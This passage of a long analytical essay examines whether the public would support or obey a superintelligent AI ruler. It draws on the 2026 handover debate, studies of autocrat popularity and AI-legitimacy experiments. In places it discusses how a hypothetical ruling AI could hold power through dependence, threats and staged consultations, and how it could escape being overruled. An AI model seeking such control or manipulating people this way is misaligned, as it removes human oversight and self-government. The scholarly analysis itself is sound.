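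Self-interest does not give people much reason to be fervent either. The economist Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). If an AI has ended malaria, everyone benefits, whether or not they defend the AI. One more defender hardly changes the outcome, so a selfish person lets others take the risk. Rulers usually get around this by rewarding their defenders individually, with jobs, housing or promotion. Colossus could do the same, but it would then have a corps of loyalists who serve for rewards, which is less than the popular devotion it predicts. Olson's reasoning also works in the ruler's favor, since selfish opponents would leave the risk of resisting to others.

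### Alexander's case for a handover

Scott Alexander, who writes the widely read blog *Astral Codex Ten*, published the strongest current version of the argument in *Against Against Handover* (October 2026). He treats the state as a service provider and argues that machines may take over its work as they do other work. On this view, people should care about who governs them about as much as they care about who runs the power station.

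Parekh (2026), in *AI: ‘Handoverism’*, credits Alexander with separating two ideas that critics often conflate. Successionism is the view that AI should replace humans as rulers of the Earth even if human interests suffer, and almost everyone who works on AI safety rejects it. Handoverism, which Alexander finds plausible, is the view that people should keep putting their own interests first, but that aligned AIs in control may serve those interests best. An AI is aligned if it reliably pursues the goals people want it to.

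His five proposals are called Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. Kemalism is the doctrine of Kemal Atatürk, the founder of modern Turkey. The Turkish army later removed several elected governments in the name of his secular republic. Claude is an AI model made by the company Anthropic. In political philosophy, a night-watchman state protects people from violence, theft and fraud and otherwise leaves them alone. A Night Watchman AI would need much less justification than a God AI, because people would give up less of their say in exchange for safety.

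In *Handing over humanity* (2026), the scientist and writer Ruxandra Teslo says Alexander seems to prefer the proposal called God. Once people had built a godlike AI and were satisfied that it was fully aligned, he would let it choose its own direction and humanity's. He suggests simply prompting it to "please arrange the world as you see fit".

The argument from self-interest is strong because people can accept it without loving the AI, fearing it or thinking that humans deserve to be replaced. If the AI really is aligned, it provides the benefits by definition, and refusing its rule means accepting avoidable deaths to keep worse decision-makers in charge. People already give up control for their own benefit when they let a surgeon operate.

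Self-interested support is conditional, but a handover to God would be permanent, unlike a patient's choice of surgeon. Gwen could vote for it when it offered her 70 and the alternative offered 60, then have no vote left when the alternative reached 90. Alexander would require people to be convinced beforehand that the AI is aligned, but Teslo doubts that they could ever establish this. Their judgment would also have to hold for people born centuries later, who might want different things.

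Teslo estimates that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community outside the AI companies supports some version of a handover to AI, as does a larger share of the people in core roles inside them. Her figures are rough, because she based them on conversations in San Francisco, where she had lived for only three weeks. Even so, they suggest much more support than among the general public, since 59% of Americans in the Blue Rose poll rejected a world run by superintelligent AI. The difference may arise because researchers have thought harder about the alternatives, or because the field attracts people who already liked the idea.

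### What people want besides services

Teslo's main objection is that a comfortable life leaves out much of what people want. She describes the handover scenario as one in which humans are well looked after in a civilization whose direction they no longer decide. She cannot see what democracy would mean there, or when most of humanity would have consented. She also finds almost no satisfying answers to how people would remain useful to one another once machines did all the work.

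These points imply that V is lower than the AI's advocates assume, because people value governing themselves and being useful, and an AI ruler would take both away. They do not refute the support condition, and how much they lower V is an empirical question.

People seem to place only a modest value on control over a single decision. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2014), Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz had participants in Zurich either make a choice that affected their own earnings or leave it to a partner. They also measured what each option was worth to the same people as a plain gamble. Most participants kept the decision until giving it away was worth clearly more, on average about 17% more. A ruler that ended famine could easily offer that much. But the participants gave up only one choice in a laboratory game, not all their later choices as well. Adserà and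 colleagues found that people place a higher value on elections, and that finding is probably the better guide.

Usefulness may be easier to replace than Teslo fears, at least in part. In *Changing Identity* (2014), Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb followed Germans who went straight from unemployment into retirement. Their incomes and daily routines changed little, but they became markedly more satisfied with life, probably because people expect the unemployed, but not pensioners, to find work. If an AI did all the work, the shame of being without a job might disappear for everyone. But retired people still help their neighbors and look after their grandchildren, and a superintelligence might be better at that too.

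Jack Despain Zhou, who blogs as Tracing Woodgrains, objects to the idea of an AI that serves humanity's interests. He argues in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (2026) that there is no single set of interests to serve. In his view, every person and every society is a coalition of wills that struggle for control, and no settlement lets all of them win. Any permanent peace would therefore make some of them lose permanently, and Zhou thinks the losers are right to reject it.

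Abortion shows what he means. Whichever way an AI ruler settled the law, millions of people would think it had done something terrible. In a democracy, the losing side can hope to win the next election, which gives them a reason to put up with the system. Under an AI that nobody can overrule, they could only hope to change its mind. An AI could reduce the problem by letting different regions have different laws, but somebody would still have to decide who may leave a region and what happens to the children there.

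Zhou also gives a small example of what people can lose when AI helps them. A friend of his asked Claude to optimize a computer-assisted speedrun of *Pokémon Blue*, a game the friend had never run, and had a new world record after a couple of days of prompting. The friend got the record without learning the skill that used to make such a record worth having. Zhou wants a future in which people can perfect themselves. He fears one in which a machine solves all their problems and leaves them irrelevant, and he says he does not consent to that.

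Zhou's refusal is evidence that at least some people would resist a generous AI, and 302 readers liked his essay within about a day, which suggests that others agree with him. But this is weak evidence of how many people would resist. Zhou was soon to become a father and had the time and skill to write a long essay about control over one's own mind. Someone who cannot afford insulin might rank V and A differently.

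### Whether there is a better alternative

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, dislikes the idea of a handover. But in *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), he concludes that every other plan he has heard, except not building superintelligent AI at all, would either lead to something worse or soon fall apart. He thinks most AI companies and their leaders know that people deeply dislike the idea, have no better solution, and talk vaguely about democracy in the hope that somebody will think of one.

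Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, wants humans to stay in charge by using trustworthy AIs to monitor other AIs and keep them too weak to endanger the world. Mowshowitz admires this plan but points out that it requires a limit on the speed of progress, and Barak does not know a good way to set or enforce one.

Mowshowitz's view matters for the forecast because it concerns A, the value of the alternative, and p, the chance of reaching it. Rule by an AI does not have to be very good to be better than extinction. Teslo heard this reasoning from an employee of a large AI company, who said that rule by a benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome but was much better than everyone dying. The employee also believed that nobody could now prevent superintelligence. He welcomes AI rule in the sense used here, since he prefers it to the alternatives he considers available, but he sounded resigned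 to it.

His answer depends on which alternatives he counts as available. Until someone builds a superintelligence, people can still compare AI rule with not building one, and AI rule may be the worse option. Once a superintelligence exists, not building one is no longer an option. The same person could oppose a handover today and support it in ten years without any change in values, because the best alternative had become much worse.

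### The dispute over Anthropic

In late November 2026, AI companies quarrelled publicly over who wants to hand power to AI. On November 25, the news site Axios published Mills's *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (2026). Citing unnamed sources, Mills reported that top executives increasingly opposed the view, common inside Anthropic, that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Critics thought this could gradually lead to giving up free will. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI had warned against a "handover" of society or a loss of "agency and control", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026).

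Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that society should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security, as Castro reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). He opposes letting AI govern but thinks that letting it drive a car, design a cancer drug or write a whole program is clearly desirable in many cases, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026). He also accused rival executives of relying on slogans. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs AI at Microsoft, agreed with him, as Constantin noted in *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (2026).

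Observers disagreed about whether to believe the denial. Mowshowitz found it consistent with every public statement by Amodei that he knew of. The closest he could find to contrary evidence was a slide from a 2023 Anthropic presentation that mentioned a "utopia ruled by God in a box", and he doubted the company had fully approved it. He also thought the Axios report was uncharitable, since anyone who lets an AI write code has already given it some decision-making power.

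In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (2026), Connor Williams argues that support for a handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit. According to Parekh, one of them, the co-founder Tom Brown, spoke of a "handoff" in a 2025 interview. Amodei once named Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which kindly AIs run a society of plenty, as the closest picture of a good future. The Straits Times observed that his reply did not address his earlier remarks.

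Someone can expect a handoff without wanting one, and can admire a novel without proposing its system of government. Amodei is on record as opposing AI rule as defined here, because people can overrule an AI that answers to democratic processes. The public record isn't enough to establish what Anthropic's employees believe. Everyone in the quarrel also had a commercial interest in it. Anthropic had sold shares to the public the week before, and its critics run competing companies.

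All the executives involved treated support for AI rule as something to be accused of. If they had thought that promising peace and plenty would win the public over, one of them might have done so.

### Approval of human autocrats

No AI has won support by making people richer, but many human rulers have tried to. In *The Popularity of Authoritarian Leaders* (2020), the economist Sergei Guriev and the political scientist Daniel Treisman analyzed Gallup surveys from more than 140 countries between 2006 and 2016. Better economic performance raised approval of leaders in both autocracies and democracies, and people's impressions of the economy roughly tracked the real figures. Feeling safe from crime also raised approval of autocrats, an effect the researchers did not find in democracies. Both results suggest that Colossus could win support, since it promises order as well as wealth.

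Russia shows how large the effect can be. Boris Yeltsin began the 1990s as a hero and ended the decade with approval in single digits after years of economic collapse. Vladimir Putin then presided over a boom, and his ratings rose sharply. Treisman's *Presidential Popularity in a Hybrid Regime* (2011) found that the public's view of the economy explained most of the difference, although wars, terrorist attacks and control of the media also played a part.

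Later events in Russia fit the theory less well. The independent Levada Center measured Putin's approval at 65% in January 2014 and at more than 80% after Russia annexed Crimea that March. It stayed there through 2015, while the economy shrank and real wages fell by roughly a tenth. Many Russians evidently cared more about national pride than about their pay. In 2018 the government announced that it would raise the retirement age, and his approval dropped from 79% to 67% within about a month. People had tolerated the recession, but they were angry about losing pension years they had counted on.

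An AI would find it hard to win support the way Putin did by annexing Crimea. He could offer Russians a victory that felt like their own, but an AI that ruled every country would have no rival nation to defeat, so it would have to rely more on delivering benefits.

Some people surveyed in autocracies are afraid to criticize the ruler. Approval can also rise along with growth even if growth isn't the cause. Two studies of democracies avoid both problems, because people there can answer freely and chance largely determined who received help.

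Marco Manacorda, Edward Miguel and Andrea Vigorito studied a cash program for poor families in Uruguay in *Government Transfers and Political Support* (2011). Families just below a cut-off on a poverty score received monthly payments, while nearly identical families just above it did not. Recipients were 11 to 13 percentage points more likely to prefer the current government to the previous one. The difference was still there after the payments ended, but this doesn't rule out purely conditional support, because the researchers asked only a few months later, when the same government was in office and might well have helped the same families again.

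Over a longer period, gratitude fades. When the Elbe flooded in August 2002, weeks before an election, Gerhard Schröder's government sent large amounts of aid to the affected parts of Germany. Michael Bechtel and Jens Hainmueller, in *How Lasting Is Voter Gratitude?* (2011), estimated that the response gained his party 7 percentage points in the flooded districts. About a quarter of that gain remained at the 2005 election, and none remained by 2009.

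So benefits do win support, enough to change votes, but that support seems to need renewing with further benefits. An AI that cured cancer in its second year of rule would get little thanks for it in its thirtieth, when most people would take the cure for granted, as they now do clean water. It could keep producing new benefits for far longer than a human government could, but each would have to impress people who were used to the last.

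Human rulers are an imperfect guide because a superintelligence might far outperform every human government. Even the most successful autocrat has provided growth of perhaps 10% a year, and citizens could see other countries doing nearly as well under elected governments. Even if people supported a superintelligence only for its results, their support could last for generations because the results never faltered, and it would be hard to distinguish from loyalty.

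### Dependence

A ruler can also keep support by making the alternatives worse. Suppose the AI neglects Gwen's town, and the value of her life under it drops from 70 to 45. Meanwhile, the chemists who could have made her father's drug have retired, and nobody has trained replacements. A restored parliament would now give her a life worth 30. She supports the AI as firmly as before, although it treats her much worse and she would have been better off if it had never come to power.

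Mexico's Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI) held power in this way for much of its 71 years in office. In *Voting for Autocracy* (2006), Beatriz Magaloni describes how the party directed public money to towns that voted for it and withheld money from towns that elected the opposition. Poor towns could not do without the money, so they kept voting for the PRI even after economic crises in the 1980s had ruined its reputation for competence. Richer towns, which needed the money less, tended to switch to the opposition first. The PRI lost the presidency in 2000.

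Mexican voters had an opposition that could take over the treasury and run it, but people who depended on a superintelligence might have no such alternative. The PRI had to punish disloyal towns deliberately, while an AI could become indispensable just by doing its work well, as people lost the skills they no longer used. This process is well under way within AI companies. The Straits Times reported that Claude was already writing more than 90% of Anthropic's codebase in September and was speeding up the development of its own successor.

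Competition makes it hard for any one organization to hold back. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon, whom Mowshowitz quotes, observed that it is easy to oppose handing control to AI in principle, but that organizations keep turning more of themselves over to it because the ones that do so succeed. Teslo reports that some people in the industry want an outside force to stop them because they feel unable to stop on their own. Companies that each act in their own interest may together arrive at an arrangement that few of them would have chosen.

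People who depend on a ruling AI may come to think better of it, as well as fear losing it. *More than Fair* (2011), by Jojanneke van der Toorn, Tom Tyler and John Jost, reports five studies of authorities such as teachers and police. People who depended more on an authority for something they cared about tended to see it as more legitimate, and differences in how fairly or favorably it had treated them did not explain this. However, these authorities had limited powers, and seeing an authority as somewhat more legitimate is far from loving it.

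Dependence can also turn people against a ruler. In January 1977 the Egyptian government announced cuts to subsidies on flour and other staples. Crowds rioted for two days in Cairo, Alexandria and other cities, dozens of people died, and President Anwar Sadat restored the subsidies. Millions of Egyptians relied on the government for cheap bread, and they were willing to fight the government to keep it. Gwen's neighbors might defend the AI's drug factory with the same determination, even against the AI itself.

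## Whether good results make AI decisions legitimate to the public

Gwen's neighbors could want everything the AI makes and still believe it has no right to govern them. If government is a service, as Scott Alexander argues, that objection should fade once the service is good enough. Researchers have been testing small versions of this claim since about 2019. They tell people a human or an AI made some decision, then ask how fair, trustworthy or acceptable the decision is.

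### Input, throughput and output

Legitimacy, in the empirical sense, is people's belief that a ruler has the right to decide and that they ought to obey it. A ruler can have it without deserving it. *Public Perceptions of Judges’ Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making* describes the legitimacy of courts as public support for their authority regardless of how individual cases turn out. A man regards a court as legitimate if he pays damages because it ordered him to, even though he thinks the judge was wrong, but not if he accepts only the rulings that suit him.

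The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf divided legitimacy into two parts in 1999, and Vivien Schmidt later added a third. Input legitimacy comes from people having a say, mainly through elections and public debate. Output legitimacy comes from good results, such as peace and prosperity. Throughput legitimacy comes from the process between the two, when officials reach decisions openly and fairly and can be held to account.

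Suppose two hospitals in Gwen's district want the same scanner, and an AI must choose between them. The decision has input legitimacy if residents voted on what the health budget is for, throughput legitimacy if the AI hears both hospitals and applies one published rule to them, and output legitimacy if the scanner goes where it saves the most lives.

A superintelligence could do very well on output legitimacy (good results) and probably well on throughput legitimacy (fair process). Input legitimacy (citizens' say in decisions) is harder, because an AI ruler could consult people every day and understand them better than any parliament does, but their answers would not bind it. Its legitimacy therefore depends largely on whether good results and fair treatment can make up for the lack of a binding vote.

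### Tyler on why people obey

Legitimacy helps a ruler because people who think they ought to obey need less watching. The main evidence comes from the American psychologist Tom Tyler's *Why People Obey the Law* (1990). Tyler interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago in 1984, and 804 of them again a year later. He asked how often they broke everyday laws like those against speeding and littering, how likely they thought they were to get caught, and whether they felt obliged to obey the law.

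People who felt more obliged to obey the law broke fewer laws, even after Tyler accounted for their fear of getting caught. Their views of the police and courts depended more on how fairly those authorities had treated them than on whether they had got what they wanted. Fair treatment included politeness, neutrality and a chance to tell their side.

This would favor an AI ruler, which could be polite and consistent with everyone and always have time to listen. In 1990 Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley reported that students judged a decision fairer when they could give their opinion on it, even if they spoke only after it was final. Tyler and Lind's explanation is that being heard shows people that the authority respects them as members of the group. A machine is not a member of the group, so its attention might mean less to them.

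Critics doubt that fair treatment causes obedience. Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep argued in *Procedural Justice and Legal Compliance* (2017) that most of the evidence is correlational. Law-abiding people may think better of the police, or get better treatment because they are polite. The pattern also may not hold everywhere. When Justice Tankebe surveyed residents of Accra, Ghana, their willingness to cooperate with the police depended on how well they thought the police fought crime, and fairness made little difference. Good results might therefore win an AI more support where human governments have failed to keep people safe.

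Tankebe and Anthony Bottoms have also objected to how researchers measure legitimacy, because a person who agrees that "people should obey the police" may just feel powerless. That problem would be much worse in a survey about a ruler nobody could remove.

### The same budget from three deciders

Starke and Lünich (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making*, ran the first experiment to apply the three-part scheme to AI government. It was small, with 572 people recruited from a German online panel in April 2019. All of them read how the European Union divides its annual budget and saw the same pie chart of spending. One group read that EU politicians had decided the budget, as they do now, another that an AI could decide it alone, and the rest that an AI could propose a budget for politicians to pass.

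The table compares the two AI arrangements with politicians alone on five-point scales. An asterisk marks a difference that could easily be due to chance.

| What people rated | AI alone | AI proposes, politicians decide |
|---|---|---|
| Input: citizens could influence the decision | −0.49 | −0.26 |
| Throughput: the process was fair and appropriate | −0.35 | −0.07* |
| Output: the budget would achieve its goals | −0.22 | −0.08* |
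| Output: acceptance of the decision | −0.35 | +0.03* |

AI alone scored lowest on all three parts, although the gaps were modest. The politicians were a low standard for comparison, since people gave them only 1.90 out of 5 for input. When politicians made the final decision, people lost confidence only in their own influence. This fits a 2024 study cited in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), in which more than 60% of participants would approve of decisions weighted 25% to AI and 75% to politicians.

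Starke and Lünich found that people thought an identical budget would achieve less if an AI had drawn it up, although the researchers had expected AI to be rated well on results. People seem to have judged the likely results partly by who was responsible for them. An AI ruler might face the same prejudice at first, even if its policies were excellent.

The participants were volunteers with an average age of 47, and 59% had a university-level education. More importantly, the AI was hypothetical, so participants had no track record to judge it by and had to guess how well it would do. In 2019, a low guess was reasonable. The experiment therefore shows little about how people would view an AI that had governed well for ten years.

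### More trust, less control

People might react differently if they knew the AI's benefits. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, tested this on 1,198 people in Britain. Each participant read about tax administration, welfare claims and bail decisions. Some descriptions explained how officials do the work now, and others explained how AI could do it and what the benefits would be. A third set described the same benefits but added one of three risks: the state could no longer manage without the AI, people could not effectively challenge its decisions, or nobody could properly see how it reached them.

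Reading about the benefits raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71 on a seven-point scale, but it also raised the feeling of losing control from 4.14 to 4.50. An AI ruler would present people with roughly the same trade-off between trust in government and a sense of control over it.

When a description included any of the risks, trust fell below the level for human officials, and the feeling of losing control rose to about 5.4. Around two-thirds of these readers wanted the state to use less AI. These risks come close to describing AI rule. The researchers predict "failure by success", in which AI wins support through early improvements and loses it as people notice what they have given up.

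The experiment probably makes that outcome look more likely than it is. The benefits it described were the ordinary ones of better administration, and a larger benefit, such as a cure for dementia, might outweigh a paragraph about dependence. The descriptions of human officials also didn't list matching benefits, so some of the rise in trust may just be a response to good news about public services.

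Experience with an AI may also change people's views less than information about AI does. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026) describes an experiment by Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv on more than 1,500 workers, who received tasks from either a human manager or an "AI boss". Weeks later, working for the AI boss had made little difference to workers' views on AI in government. Factual information about AI changed those views much more. A boss in an online job has far less power than a government, but the result suggests that an AI ruler that controlled what people heard about AI could strongly influence whether they thought its rule was legitimate.

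### People who lose

A ruler needs legitimacy most when it decides against someone. In *Ruled by robots* (2024), Chugunova and Luhan had participants earn money in a series of tasks, and then a human or an algorithm could redistribute the earnings between them. More than 60% chose the algorithm to decide, but participants rated the decisions more favorably when a human made them. Their ratings depended mainly on how much money they got and on their own idea of a fair division. They strongly disliked divisions that fitted no principle of fairness.

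German university students rated an AI and a lecturer about equally fair and trustworthy as deciders in a study by Esch, Fares and colleagues (2026), *AI-Based Decision Making*. Lecturers in 39 courses told students that either the lecturer or an AI would assign their seminar topics. The same simple algorithm assigned all of them, and lecturers who were supposed to be deciding for themselves took a break of a few minutes to make the claim believable. The ratings, from a final sample of 329 students, depended instead on whether students liked their topic.

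The students rated both the topic and the process themselves, so a cheerful student might have rated both highly. Esch, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *AI Resource Allocation*, avoided this problem in a related online experiment by showing 929 people favorable or unfavorable decisions by an AI. The outcome was again the strongest predictor of perceived fairness, trust and acceptance. But the experiment had no human decision-maker for comparison, so it cannot show whether people forgive a human more readily for a bad result.

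These findings seem to support the idea that good results are enough. However, people who call a decision fair because it favors them may be reporting satisfaction rather than a belief that it is legitimate. For a decision to be legitimate to them, they would have to accept it even when they got a bad seminar topic or, in Gwen's case, when her father's drug went to someone else.

Success also does not always close the gap in trust between humans and machines. *Artificial fairness?*, a 2021 experiment with 642 people, described a police decision, made by a human or an algorithm, that turned out well or badly. Success raised trust in both by about the same amount. People trusted the algorithm about as much as the human for decisions about an individual, but much less for decisions about a whole area, where an algorithm that succeeded was trusted no more than a human who failed. Governments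 mostly make decisions about whole areas and populations, so this is a bad sign for an AI ruler, although the participants had nothing at stake.

In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) asked 181 Americans to vote on three proposals, including a minimum wage of $30 an hour. After each vote, every participant was told that the group had decided against them. Some had first explored a display of other participants, with recordings of interviews in which they described their lives and opinions. An AI had conducted the interviews and predicted how each person would vote.

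The display raised trust in the decision by 0.71 standard deviations, a large effect. Willingness to abide by it rose by only 0.34, and the evidence for that was weaker. People's opinions on the proposals hardly changed, so some losers apparently trusted the decision more while still disagreeing with it.

Participants whom the AI had interviewed felt more heard, but the display raised their trust by only about 0.18 standard deviations. The researchers suggest that people who had invested more in the process may have resented a loss more. One participant said that if a vote failed, "I wouldn't feel that I was heard."

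The researchers created these false majorities by choosing which people to display, so that most would seem to oppose whatever the participant wanted. Participants who saw this misleading picture trusted the decision more than those who saw nothing. An AI ruler could stage public consultations in the same way, and much more convincingly. But the participants believed that other people had outvoted them and that the AI was only an interviewer and forecaster. They might have accepted the decision less readily if the AI had overruled the majority.

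### How much better the AI would have to be

A few experiments give people figures for how well human and algorithmic decision-makers perform. In *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, Bansak and Paulson (2024) surveyed about 9,000 Americans. About 3,000 of them chose whether a human or an algorithm should decide which defendants to release before trial or which bank loans to grant. The researchers randomly varied the figures for crime or unpaid loans and for wrongful refusals.

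When performance was equal on average, people chose the human judge 7.6 percentage points more often than the algorithm, and the human bank manager 4.3 points more often. But they were as likely to choose the algorithm as an otherwise identical judge if the crime rate among defendants it wrongly released was 8 points lower. For loans, the study's estimates imply that a default rate about one point lower would be enough to offset the preference for a human. A superintelligence might easily make both improvements.

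Much of the preference for humans came from people who believed humans do better in real life. About 40% of those judging the release decisions thought humans were both fairer and more effective, and they chose the human 63% of the time. Another 33% thought the same of algorithms and chose the algorithm 56% of the time. Years of visibly better government by AI could change these beliefs and, as a result, the preference for humans.

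Human governments might also lose some legitimacy by comparison with AI. The University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers* describes a study that asked more than 11,000 people in eight countries about discrimination in public-sector hiring. Thinking of AI as a possible alternative made them more critical of human recruiters.

People seem to want more than accuracy from decisions made about them. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) asked 1,919 American job seekers to choose between pairs of hiring systems. The systems wrongly rejected 10%, 20% or 30% of qualified applicants, and their other features varied separately.

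| Change to the hiring system | Rise in the chance that people choose it |
|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 points |
| A human makes the final decision, with AI help | 27.2 points |
| A rejected applicant can have a human look again | 15.6 points |
| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | 12.9 points |
| The system gives a meaningful explanation | 12.8 points |
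| An independent body checks for bias | 6.8 points |

People valued having a human decide about as much as 19 fewer wrongful rejections per hundred qualified applicants. If that trade-off held down to zero errors, they would like a perfect AI only about as much as a human-run system that wrongly rejected 19% of qualified applicants, and they would prefer a human-run system that wrongly rejected 10%. Accuracy in hiring cannot exceed 100%, which limits how much support an AI can gain from it, but the benefits of a superintelligent government have no such obvious limit.

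Participants valued the right to a second look about equally whether the system made many mistakes or few. This suggests that people want it partly for its own sake, perhaps because it shows respect, though they may also have doubted the stated error rates. An AI ruler could not fully grant this right without ceasing to rule, but it could explain its decisions or have a second AI review each case. The experiment did not include review by a second AI.

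In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) found less interest in appeals. Telling people in a British sample that they could challenge an AI's rejection of a welfare claim made no clear difference to whether they wanted the AI to decide. Wang's job seekers saw two systems side by side, which makes a missing right easy to notice. People who live under a single system may think less about the right to appeal.

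When an AI was as fast and accurate as a public servant, the same British participants leaned only slightly toward the human, averaging 45 on a scale from 0 (public servant) to 100 (AI). But current benefit claimants were about six points less willing than non-claimants to let an AI decide, and a separate American sample showed a gap of the same size. Non-claimants also overestimated how willing claimants would be, even when they could earn money for guessing correctly. A majority could therefore call an AI ruler legitimate while misjudging the views of the people who depend on it most.

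Greater ability might even make an AI seem less legitimate if it meant people could no longer follow its reasoning. *Position* (2026), which argues for building AI that reasons as humans do, asked people to choose among equally accurate systems for 16 kinds of task. A clear majority preferred the system with humanlike reasoning for five of the tasks, including bail, medical allocation and military targeting. In an experiment on child protection in Finland, *Algorithmic governance* (2025) found that transparency and human discretion both raised perceived legitimacy. The effects were larger among 842 senior administrators than among 3,245 citizens, so officials might object to an opaque AI more than the public would.

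### What a decisive experiment would look like

None of these experiments tests an AI that participants know from experience to govern better than humans, though the table shows how close the main ones come. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of attitudes to AI and found that the empirical ones almost never covered even artificial general intelligence, a less extreme idea than superintelligence.

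| Experiment | Compares AI with human deciders? | Is the AI better? | Does the participant win or lose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starke and Lünich | Yes | No, same budget | Neither |
| Wuttke and colleagues | Yes | Text describes benefits | Neither |
| Chugunova and Luhan | Yes | No | Both occur, for small sums |
| Fulay and colleagues | No | Not tested | Always loses |
| Bansak and Paulson | Yes | Sometimes, by stated figures | Neither |
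| Wang and colleagues | AI alone or with a human | Sometimes, by stated figures | Imagines applying |
| Dong and colleagues | Yes | Often faster, never more accurate | Imagines claiming |

Bansak and Paulson come closest to testing whether good results make AI decisions legitimate, but reading a performance figure on a screen is a weak substitute for knowing how well a decider performs. Their participants rated the human deciders' performance higher overall, even though the humans' figures were no better than the algorithms'.

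A decisive experiment could use an online game that runs for several weeks and pays real money. Groups of players would run farms that share a river, so someone would have to divide the water. Every group would start by spending some time under an elected council of players and some under an AI, and would earn far more under the AI. Players would then know from their own income which governed better.

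The researchers would next randomly assign each group to the council or the AI, and let half the groups under each overturn its decisions by vote. They would also impose a water tax, at the same rates in every group, that would cost some players a lot and help others. Players would say whether the decider had the right to set the tax, and separately whether they trusted it and were satisfied. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* recommends keeping such measures separate in research on medical AI. Wang and colleagues' study shows why this is needed, since job seekers were more willing to apply to employers that used AI hiring than to call AI hiring legitimate.

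Finally, players would get a chance to evade the tax without anyone in the game finding out. In *Institutions and Behavior* (2010), Pedro Dal Bó, Andrew Foster and Louis Putterman used a game to measure the effect of having a say. Their players cooperated more under a rule they had chosen by vote than under the same rule imposed by a computer. The AI in the new experiment would have a record of governing well, which that computer lacked.

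The most informative players would be those who lost money when an AI they knew to be the better governor imposed a tax they could not overturn. If they paid the tax as often as the losers under a council that the group could overrule, and agreed that the AI had the right to tax them, good results would have made up for their lack of a vote. If they evaded the tax but still preferred the AI to the council, they would welcome its rule without finding it legitimate. The game would be a mild test, because players could quit at any time and would risk only their winnings.

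## Fear and the opinions it hides

Players in an online game would risk only their winnings by defying an AI, whereas the people Colossus addresses would risk their lives. Fear can make people obey a ruler they detest. It also makes them hide what they think, even from people who agree with them.

### When threats produce obedience

Cesare Beccaria, an eighteenth-century Italian jurist, argued that people weigh the likely punishment for a crime against what they would gain from it. The economist Gary Becker gave the idea a mathematical form in 1968. Let q be the chance that the ruler punishes someone who disobeys, S the severity of the punishment, and G the gain from disobeying. In the simplest version, a person obeys as long as

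qS > G

Suppose Gwen, who rates her life under the AI at 70 out of 100, would get 3 points of satisfaction from printing leaflets against it. If the penalty is death, she could lose all 70, so a 5% chance of getting caught is enough to stop her (0.05 × 70 = 3.5). If the penalty is a fine that lowers her rating by 6 points, the AI has to catch more than half of the people who print leaflets to deter her. An AI that caught all of them could deter her with a penalty of 4 points.

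The chance of punishment seems to matter more than its severity. Daniel Nagin reviewed the research on crime in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) and concluded that a higher risk of getting caught deters people, while making long prison sentences longer adds little.

Threats also work less well when a ruler punishes people who obey. If r is the chance that an obedient person suffers the same punishment, obeying lowers the risk by only q − r, and the condition becomes (q − r)S > G. During Stalin's purges the secret police arrested people to fill quotas, so loyalty offered little protection.

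Fear is an emotion as well as the calculation that the formula describes. The political scientist Lauren Young tested its emotional effect in *The Psychology of State Repression* (2018). She randomly assigned 671 opposition supporters in Zimbabwe to either an exercise that induced mild fear or a neutral one. The frightened participants were much less willing to dissent, both in their stated intentions and in their behavior during the experiment. They also became more pessimistic about their prospects and less willing to take risks. The real danger was the same for both groups, so a ruler can apparently reduce dissent by keeping people frightened, without catching any more dissidents.

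Outside the laboratory, repression can have the opposite effect. Young and Adrienne LeBas, in *Repression and dissent in moments of uncertainty*, tracked Zimbabweans in the months around the 2018 election, when the government cracked down unexpectedly. Exposure to repression or to other people's dissent made people more inclined to dissent themselves. The election might have changed who governed the country, which could explain their defiance. Few people would see a chance to change who rules under a ruler like Colossus, so its threats would probably produce more fear than defiance, and perhaps some wonder.

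### Kuran's theory of hidden opposition

Gwen's praise for the AI at staff meetings may not be sincere. In *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), the economist Timur Kuran based a theory of revolution on what he called preference falsification, or publicly stating a view one does not hold because of social or political pressure. In his model, a person's private preference is what they would express in a secret ballot. Their public position depends on the rewards and punishments for taking each side, and on how much they dislike pretending. Joining the opposition becomes more rewarding as it grows, so people who privately want change keep quiet while the opposition looks weak.

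Their silence misleads everyone, including other people who want change. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah of Iran fled the country, a CIA study found his position very secure. In June 1978 the Shah still believed that the demonstrators came from a fanatical fringe. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, said publicly that the monarchy was about to fall, but according to Kuran, he told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive.

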